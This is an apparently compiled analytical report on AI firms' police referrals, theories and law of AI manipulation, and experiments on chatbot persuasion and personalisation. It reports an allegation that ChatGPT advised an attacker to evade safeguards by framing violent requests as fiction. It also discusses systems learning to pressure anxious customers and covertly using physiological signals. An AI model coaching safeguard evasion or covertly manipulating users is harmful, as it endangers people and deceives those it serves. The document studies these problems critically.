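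In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California over the same failure, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). That month, the magazine *Mother Jones* alleged that ChatGPT had also advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. If the allegation is true, it shows a weakness in any system that has to distinguish violent fiction from real plans.

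A single case chosen because it ended in a massacre isn't enough to conclude that the old threshold was too high, since it doesn't show how many other users wrote similar things and harmed nobody. To set a threshold, OpenAI would need to know what happened to everyone it had banned for violent content, including those it never reported.

### Whether to tell the police

OpenAI now refers users to the police fairly often. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that it made more than 200 referrals between July and September. That is about one for every four million weekly users, based on user numbers from October 2025. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of the year. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic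 also reported two conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so.

The main argument for reporting is that it can prevent killings, and a case from Florida is probably the best evidence. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her with a gun in the car park of her gym. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the chats to the local sheriff. Detectives compared the chats with messages he had sent the woman. He was arrested in May 2026, pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.

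This case is persuasive because the police had the woman's own evidence as well as the chats, but nobody can know whether the man would have attacked her. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

A case from Brazil is harder to judge. A 36-year-old farmer spent about two months discussing with ChatGPT how he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him on 19 June, a day before they believed he planned to act. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries a BBC report, says police found bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose at his home. A police chief said everything the platform had reported proved correct, but the man's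 lawyer said he had only been talking nonsense to a chatbot.

He spent 54 days in custody and had not been charged when the BBC reported on the case. The referral may have saved a child if he was dangerous, but if he wasn't, he was held because of a mistaken inference. The noose could also mean that he was mainly a danger to himself, in which case he needed medical care at least as much as detention.

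Police may also receive too little of the conversation to judge it. The farmer's lawyer complained that OpenAI had handed over his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that the Florida file also contained only the user's side. Without the replies, an investigator can't tell whether the chatbot was questioning the user, encouraging him or helping him write a story. Experts interviewed in Diniz's *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (2026) stress the need to examine the full context.

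The privacy objection applies before any call to the police, because a company has to scan everyone's conversations and let its staff read some of them to find the few users who might be dangerous. Even at the strict threshold in the example above, reviewers would open the chats of 399,000 people a week who had not written about suicidal plans. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a company voluntarily disclose user data in an emergency, but according to APPSO it sets no specific safety standard, so the company largely decides what counts as an emergency.

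People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. Therapists have faced this dilemma since the *Tarasoff* case of the 1970s, in which a California court held that they have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. APPSO warns that ChatGPT users who fear surveillance may censor themselves, which would make those who most need help harder to find, but it gives no measurements of this effect. It also reports that OpenAI does not refer cases of self-harm to the police, which limits the risk for suicidal users.

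This objection matters little if a frightened user would tell a friend or a doctor instead. But if they would tell nobody, the service loses its chance to calm them down, and a threshold lowered to catch more attackers could leave fewer honest conversations in which to detect them.

Better data could settle part of the argument. OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, but Rijo notes that the company supports this with two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer. OpenAI has not disclosed how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those numbers. Even a full count of arrests would not show how many attacks the referrals prevented, because nobody learns what the person would have done, just as a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

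## What separates help from manipulation

A company that has inferred something about a customer still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose a woman's boiler breaks in January and she asks a heating company's chatbot about a replacement. She asks several times about paying in instalments and apologises for taking so long. The chatbot correctly infers that she is anxious and short of money. It could then do any of four things:

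- It recommends a reconditioned boiler that costs half as much as the one she asked about.
- It explains the instalment terms one step at a time and checks that she has followed.
- It recommends a loan, because the repayments would cost her less than running electric heaters while she saves up.
- It tells her that nobody should have to face another freezing night, and that today's price may not last.

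The first three look like help and the fourth looks like manipulation, although all four use the same inference. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and their answers lead to different conclusions about cases that a chatbot is likely to produce.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which steers people's decisions in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Persuasion, by contrast, appeals openly to a person's judgment. Coercion leaves people only one acceptable option, but they know what is happening and why they are complying, whereas manipulated people don't fully understand why they acted as they did. Manipulators usually strengthen their influence by targeting a particular person's weaknesses, but this definition requires only that the influence be hidden.

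The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what must be out in the open. Must a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets also explain why such pictures work? Susser and colleagues answer that smokers can guess roughly why the warnings are there, and that this is enough. It would be different if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would drink instead. By the same reasoning, the boiler customer can assume that the chatbot recommends a loan because it suits her. If the real reason is a commission from the lender, the recommendation is manipulative even if every figure in it is correct.

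On this account, the hurried sale is manipulative if the customer doesn't know that her worry triggered it. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Uber sent drivers messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" when they tried to stop work. They conclude that this wasn't manipulation, because the drivers could see what Uber was doing and the messages were not closely targeted. They would worry about manipulation if Uber had secretly timed the messages to arrive when drivers' bills were coming due.

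This account has more trouble with open pressure, such as the chatbot saying, "You sound worried, so why not settle this today?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) points out that people commonly count nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulation, although they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues deny that these are manipulation, arguing that someone who could not resist the pressure was coerced, and someone who could resist but didn't was persuaded by bad reasons. This seems too simple for a frightened customer, since fear can weaken her judgment without taking away her choice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes legal definitions, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

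### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) instead defines manipulation by the manipulator's aim, which is to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. In his view, beliefs should be true and relevant to the decision. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

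In an example from Noggle that resembles the hurried sale, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. The threat to her job is real and Jack hides nothing about it, but it is irrelevant to which family they should visit. Similarly, a cold house is a good reason to buy a boiler but a poor reason to skip comparing prices. If the price really goes up tomorrow, that is relevant, and the chatbot can calmly tell the customer. It manipulates her if it invents the deadline or dwells on the cold to frighten her, whether or not she notices.

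Noggle judges the attempt by what the influencer believes the ideals to be. Just as someone who sincerely says something false isn't lying, a salesman who sincerely believes that worried customers should buy at once isn't manipulating them. Noggle accepts this result and adds that sincere influence can still be wrong for other reasons. But this standard makes manipulation hard to prove, because an accuser has to know what the salesman believed. It is also unclear whether a chatbot has such beliefs at all.

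Nagging is a problem for this account too, since it doesn't obviously create a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle proposes in a 2025 book that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. When the manipulator uses pressure, the mistake is acting against one's own better judgment. A customer makes this mistake if she knows she should get a second quote but buys to end the conversation. It is still an open question whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

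### The well-meant nudge

The two accounts lead to opposite conclusions about the first use if the chatbot doesn't disclose it. Suppose it lists the cheapest boilers first without saying why. This is a **nudge**, a term that Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced for a change in how options are presented that predictably affects choices without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives.

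The silent nudge is not manipulation on Noggle's account, because it directs the customer's attention to something that matters to her. He compares such influence to a psychologist's use of conditioning to give patients desires that fit what they think they should do. Susser and colleagues would count the nudge as manipulation if the chatbot's operator meant it to stay hidden. They imagine someone who plans to spend the evening drinking but agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends secretly arrange for her to see articles about alcohol and weight gain, and she decides not to drink. The decision is better by her own standards, but she would feel manipulated if she found out what they had done.

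Defenders of nudging reply that a list has to be in some order, so some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a commuter on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to push a job rival out the door on purpose. The example shows that deliberate influence needs a justification even where some influence is unavoidable, but not that it can never be justified, since the commuter means harm and the chatbot doesn't.

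On a common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it, so an influence can be manipulative without being wrong overall. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may be justified, but it would have been better to find an open way to help. A chatbot can almost always help openly, for example by saying, "I've put the cheaper ones first because you asked about the cost." If a nudge would stop working once the customer knew about it, it probably wasn't giving her a reason.

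### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

So far, this section has considered how the chatbot influences the customer, but not how she fares afterwards. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes **process harm**, which is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, from **outcome harm**, which results from what the person comes to believe or do.

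The paper, mostly by researchers at Google, also defines both kinds of influence for AI. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make people's decision-making worse. Unlike rational persuasion, manipulation always involves some process harm, meaning harm from the way a person is influenced. Either can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder.

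| | It turns out well | It turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives sound reasons | She takes the loan and repays it easily | She takes the loan, loses her job and defaults |
| The chatbot plays on her worry | She buys in a hurry and happens to get a bargain | She buys in a hurry and overpays |

A company that judged its chatbot only by complaints and defaults would overlook manipulation when the customer happened to get a good deal, and would blame the chatbot when sound advice turned out badly. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that companies have focused too much on outcomes, which depend heavily on the individual. Counting calories, for example, may be good for one user but dangerous for another who is already underweight. In their view, how a chatbot influences people is easier to address directly, and improving it should also prevent many bad outcomes. They concede that manipulation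 is hard to separate from legitimate influence in practice, since a fitness coach may cite solid health research and shame the client in the same conversation.

Under their definition, an argument in technical language that the listener can't follow doesn't count as rational persuasion, however sound it is. Explaining the instalments step by step is therefore part of giving the customer a reason at all. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation itself, and think that fitting good reasons to a person can even be a responsibility. But they expect that knowing a person is anxious would also make scare tactics work better on them.

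They treat exploitation, which means unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances, as separate from manipulation. A lender can clearly state a ruinous interest rate to someone who has nowhere else to borrow. The lender may be wronging her even though it hasn't hidden anything or distorted her reasoning. Some of the payday-loan recommendations in the tests by Wu and colleagues could be wrong in the same way, even where a model described the loan honestly.

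### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Noggle's account of manipulation, like that of Susser and colleagues, requires an intention. A chatbot may not have intentions in the human sense, and the company that runs it may never have wanted to pressure anxious people.

Suppose that the heating company lets its software choose between a neutral closing message and an urgent one, and rewards it only for sales. The neutral message sells to 10% of customers, anxious or not. The urgent one sells to 14% of anxious customers but only 8% of the others. If a third of customers are anxious, sending everyone the urgent message sells to 10% overall, the same as the neutral one. Sending it only to anxious customers, and the neutral message to the rest, raises sales to 11.3%. Software that learns which customers respond to which message can learn to do this even if nobody has programmed it to look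 for anxiety.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* explains why we can't simply drop intention from the definition of manipulation. In its example, someone does something that suddenly fills a man called Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This affects his desires without going through his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. The sales software differs in that it sends the urgent message because of the effect it has. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, draws the line differently. For him, manipulators are careless about whether their methods show people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Software rewarded only for sales fits this description well.

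*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that a definition of manipulation might use, each of which has problems.

| Feature | In the boiler case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Pressure raises sales, and training rewards sales | The system may never learn to act on the incentive |
| Intent | The system uses pressure because of its effect on sales | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
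| Covertness | The customer doesn't know that her worry triggered the pressure | It is unclear how much she would need to know |
| Harm | The pressure leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been | Somebody has to decide what counts as worse off |

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean only that it makes sense to describe the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One way to test for intent is to change what the behaviour achieves. For example, if urgent messages to anxious customers stopped increasing sales and the software then stopped sending them, this would be evidence that it had used them to increase sales. If it kept sending them, it might only be imitating sales talk from its training data.

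Carroll and colleagues stress that attributing intent to a system doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. Whether the software intended anything also makes little difference to the customer. It matters more that the pressure falls systematically on anxious people and that the company can detect and stop it.

### Three questions about any use

Accuracy can't separate help from manipulation in the four uses, because the inference is correct in all of them. A more accurate system would be better at finding both customers who need a cheaper boiler and customers it can frighten. Whether a use is help or manipulation depends mostly on three other questions.

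One difference is **whose goal** the chatbot serves. The problem arises when the company's interest differs from the customer's and the chatbot serves the company's while appearing to serve hers. Profit alone doesn't make a sale manipulative, since the company also earns money on the reconditioned boiler.

Another question is whether the company **discloses** what it is doing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, combines this question with the first by defining AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. A line about "personalised offers" in the terms and conditions would not be enough, because the customer needs to know why she is seeing this message while she is deciding. Even then, the influence may be unacceptable, as open pressure can be.

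The remaining question is whether she could **endorse** the influence if she understood it. Carroll and colleagues note that a student can knowingly ask a system to choose exercises that will improve their mathematics. For recommendation systems, they suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because a customer who got a bargain may forgive being frightened into it, and because influence can change the preferences people use to judge it.

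The cheaper boiler, the slow explanation and the loan all do well on these questions if the chatbot gives its real reasons and nobody is secretly paying it a commission. The customer could hardly endorse being frightened into a quick decision, even if the chatbot admitted what it was doing.

### When the profile itself is the problem

All this assumes that the inference is harmless until somebody misuses it. On the opposing view, a company can wrong people by profiling them, even if it uses the profile only to help. The customer who asked about boilers may not have wanted the company to know how worried or poor she was, and she had no chance to refuse.

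A company that uses what it knows about people's vulnerabilities to help them may later use it to manipulate them. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied that it let advertisers target people by emotional state. Susser and colleagues observe that many people wondered whether company policy was the only safeguard. A heating company that stores a label such as "anxious, low income" could change its policy or sell its records.

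Profiles can also lead a system to restrict people's choices in the name of helping them. When a user of Chen and colleagues' dashboard set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the holiday he had asked for. Someone who is short of money may still have good reasons to want a better boiler.

The reply is that refusing to notice distress can also be unkind. A shop assistant who sees that a customer is flustered and slows down has done nothing wrong, and El-Sayed and colleagues' view of personalisation supports a chatbot doing the same. The objection is therefore weak against a response that draws on what the customer has just said and ends with the conversation. It is much stronger against a company that combines her messages with other records, infers something she chose not to mention and stores that inference.

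In that case, the wrong is better described as a breach of privacy than as manipulation. This fits a proposal by the philosopher Sophie Gibert, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If Gibert is correct, a company can infringe the customer's privacy without influencing the customer at all, and no definition of manipulation would cover everything that is wrong with the company's conduct.

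### Where European law draws the line

The EU's AI Act bans two practices that resemble the hurried sale. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Both bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

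The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban on manipulation into components. As Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains, a practice is illegal under Article 5 only if it meets all the conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
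3. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, because the effect is enough. Applying the law therefore doesn't require settling the philosophers' dispute about machine intentions. Nor could the heating company defend itself by saying that its software had discovered the urgent message on its own.

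The third condition excludes much of what philosophers would call manipulation. If the chatbot manipulates the customer into overpaying €100 for her boiler, it has damaged her decision-making, but the loss is probably too small to count as significant harm. Frightening her into a loan she can't repay may well count. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the Act bans process harm only when serious outcome harm accompanies it or is likely to.

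The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't require manipulative techniques, so it can also apply to an openly ruinous offer. It could cover the customer if her economic situation is bad enough. Anxiety counts only if it amounts to a disability. The Commission's examples include an algorithm that aims adverts for predatory financial products at people in low-income areas who are in serious financial trouble. According to the law firm Wiggin, its examples of manipulation include chatbots that "exploit individual vulnerabilities to adopt unhealthy habits or engage in dangerous activities". The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that each case needs its own assessment and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

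European consumer law catches some cases that the AI Act misses. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders from trying to get an immediate decision by falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time, and a regulator doesn't have to show significant harm. Under the directive, knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgment also counts against a trader. A company whose system infers such a misfortune could find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

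### Emotion recognition and lie detectors

The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers the inference itself, whatever the employer or school does with it. It therefore comes closest to the view that some profiling is wrong even when the purpose is kind. One justification is that employees and students can't easily refuse. Another is that the evidence that such systems work is weak, a criticism Barrett and her co-authors made in their review of facial expressions.

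The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. A call centre may use software to track anger in its customers' voices if it tells them, but may not do so with its employees. The ban does not cover a chatbot that infers anxiety from the words of a message, although text may well be better evidence than biometric data.

The Act classifies polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk, rather than banning them, when police, migration or border authorities use them. This brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system like iBorderCtrl could therefore be legal if it met those requirements and other laws allowed it. But the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work also covers recruitment, so it would apply to an employer's lie detector that worked by reading nervousness in an applicant's face.

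These high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as these. The EU Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package kept the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, and added restrictions on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the changes mostly provided extra time.

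The EU may also blacklist ten manipulative design "traps", according to a leaked draft reported in Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The blacklist would be easier to enforce than Article 5 if, like the rule on false deadlines, it didn't require proof of significant harm in each case.

### Companion chatbots in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's bans, but some states regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. New York also requires regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person, and California requires them for users the company knows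 are minors.

These laws require companies to respond to a vulnerability, whereas the European bans mainly restrict how companies may use it. The laws requiring a response do much less to stop a company from using a lonely person's attachment to keep them talking. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision.

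Both states also exempt chatbots that only provide customer service, so neither law would protect the boiler customer. She would have to rely on general rules against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis on why these rules are hard to apply to AI. Most of the rules don't require proof of intent, but courts treat intent as key evidence, and there is little precedent for attributing intent to an algorithm. Courts also ask how a reasonable person would understand an advert, which is awkward to apply to a message written for one worried customer at one moment. A company may generate so many different messages that it can't monitor them all or recover the one she saw.

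## Whether knowing the person makes influence stronger

The worry about an urgent message aimed at an anxious customer rests on two assumptions: that chatbots can change what people think or do, and that knowing a person's weak points makes this easier. The sales figures in the boiler example were invented, but experiments with real people support the first assumption much better than the second. They also show that an assistant with a hidden aim can lead people towards worse choices without sophisticated psychology.

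### How far chatbots move people without a profile

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments (N = 76,977) in which British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. When the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, opinion moved by 8.3 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

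The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. With this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Scientific American reports that chatbots shifted attitudes even when their claims were wrong, both in this study and in a related one. In the related study, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, 2,306 US citizens talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

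The models in the British experiments date from May 2025 or earlier. Later ones may well be more persuasive, since each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasiveness. Factors other than size also matter, since two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that language models can match human persuaders, depending on how they are used. Features of the studies explained about 82% of the variation in results, but with only 12 estimates, a few features could fit that well partly by luck.

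Behaviour may be harder to change than answers on a survey. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some with another person and some with nobody. Across 572 participants, neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. The chatbot's role was to advise, so the result is weak evidence about a model instructed to raise money. In politics, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI can change behaviour.

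### What a profile can add in principle

Personalisation, or fitting a message to its recipient, helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose an argument about cost moves half of a group by 8 points and the other half by 4, while an argument about fairness does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument would move opinion by 6 points on average, while sending each person the argument that works better on them would move it by 8.

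No profile is perfect. One with a correlation of 0.4 picks the better argument for 63% of people. If the better argument moves a person by 8 points and the worse one by 4, the average shift is 0.63 × 8 + 0.37 × 4, or about 6.5 points. That is half a point more than the sender would get without the profile. If the same argument is better for everybody, even a perfect profile gains nothing.

The second situation may be common in politics. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that political messages tend to sway people in broadly similar ways, whatever their demographic traits.

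### Experiments that disagree

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides much of the evidence that personalisation works. It reports seven studies with 1,788 people, in which OpenAI's models wrote advertisements and political appeals for people with a particular trait, such as extraversion or a strong concern for fairness. Participants tended to prefer the messages that matched their own traits. Of 33 tests, 30 gave results in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

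Only the last study compared personalised messages with generic ones. The researchers had measured the personalities of its 297 participants months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement based on their most distinctive trait. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The price difference was $58 when the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions. The study found no reliable difference for Nike sneakers.

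*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people each argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms, in a live debate against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a human without them.

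The widely quoted 81.2% figure combines the effect of facing an AI with the effect of the profile. Without the profile, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the profile raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. If the profile had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about one in 25 experiments. Human debaters gained nothing detectable from the same information.

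Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from personalising messages. They showed Americans a single message of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, on one of four political issues. Some messages drew on up to nine facts about the reader, some on incorrect facts and some on none. Across 8,587 participants, generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 points, correctly personalised ones by 4.8 and wrongly personalised ones by 3.1. The gap between generic and correctly personalised messages could have been chance. Messages based on nine facts did no better than those based on one.

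In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a conversation. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, trained it on conversations labelled with those details and nine demographic and political facts, or used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points, over five times as much.

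*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message with customised messages and with interactive conversations on controversial American issues. Neither the customised messages nor the conversations were clearly more persuasive than the generic message. Participants' views moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

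| | What the model knew | Difference from the same model without a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, trip to Rome | One personality trait | 0.43 points higher on a seven-point rating, $117 more |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | One personality trait | No reliable difference |
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | Six demographic and political facts | About 49% higher odds of agreement |
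| Hackenburg and Margetts, single messages | One to nine demographic and political facts | 1.4 points lower out of 100, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | Opinion and reasons, sometimes demographic facts | 0.43 points higher out of 100 |

In all these experiments, participants supplied their profiles themselves. A company that had to infer the profiles would make mistakes, so it would probably gain less from using them.

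### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree partly because they compare personalised messages with different things. When Hackenburg and Margetts tested messages about support for NATO, the correctly personalised ones moved opinion by 5.6 points, the wrongly personalised ones by 1.0, and the generic message by 8.4. Personalisation would have looked very effective if the experiment had compared only the first two groups, even though the generic message worked better than both.

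As Matz and colleagues acknowledge, most of their studies do not show whether, for example, an extravert prefers the advertisement for extraverts because it appeals to them or because the one for introverts puts them off. The same limitation applies to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which found in samples of 440 and 804 people that participants rated real Facebook political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness. An inaccurate profile can reduce persuasion more than an accurate one increases it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a study of donation appeals, messages personalised for the wrong type of person always did worst, while correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one of two studies.

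Another explanation is that researchers have used the wrong kind of profile. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz's argument that demographic facts are useless if people don't attach much weight to them. A 50-year-old may not think about her age when considering sanctions on China. On this view, personality and moral values should work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result doesn't show that personalisation can't work, and say they expect other experiments to find benefits.

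The kind of profile can't fully explain the results, because demographic facts seemed to help in the debates and personality information has failed to help elsewhere. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), 90 people evaluated messages encouraging them to exercise, some of which drew on their personality. They rated these messages no better individually, but those who received more of them had a better impression of the messages overall. How the model uses the profile may matter as much as what is in it. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misunderstood what particular groups believe, or reduced each group to a stereotype that its members found unconvincing.

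Some topics also leave more room for personalisation. Matz and colleagues suggest that it worked better for a trip to Rome than for sneakers because a trip offers more to emphasise, such as nightlife for one person and ancient history for another. On a political question, one argument may work best on nearly everybody. The strength of people's existing opinions may matter too. Salvi and colleagues found no statistically reliable advantage for personalised GPT-4 on the topics people felt most strongly about, but that group included only a third of the debates, so this is weak evidence that the advantage disappears.

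Personalisation appears more effective when researchers measure impressions instead of behaviour. *How persuasive is personalized advertising* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) reviewed 53 experiments. According to a summary by ARF, an advertising research organisation, personalised advertisements were more persuasive on average because they seemed more relevant, and they improved people's attitudes and intentions. But *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild* ran real advertisements on Meta's platforms, written by three language models for four demographic groups, and found that personalisation did not significantly increase engagement. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that personalised letters to parents about climate change did not increase support for climate policies or willingness to donate, compared with a factual report.

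Sample size probably also explains some of the conflict. GPT-4 had a profile in only 150 of the debates, so the estimated benefit may be too high, a risk Luke warned of in small studies of cues to lying. For political opinions, the estimate of 0.43 points is the better guide because it comes from far more conversations, but it may not apply to holidays or loans.

### Learning about someone during the conversation

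Knowing the person may matter even if a profile brings only a small benefit, because a chatbot without a profile can still learn from what the person tells it. An experiment that gives a profile to only one of two chatbots therefore measures the value of knowing about the person in advance. If a participant says she opposes a new railway because it would cut through her village, both chatbots can respond to that.

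In the British experiments, conversations were more persuasive than fixed messages, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Some of this advantage may come from answering each person's objections, and some from having room for more facts. But interaction gave no clear advantage in Argyle and colleagues' American results, so responding to people may not always help.

A chatbot could also respond to signs that people don't realise they are giving. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions on everyday matters. In half of the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size after each turn, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. For the first two conversations, participants didn't know that the model could receive these signals. They rated the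 chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole experiment, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

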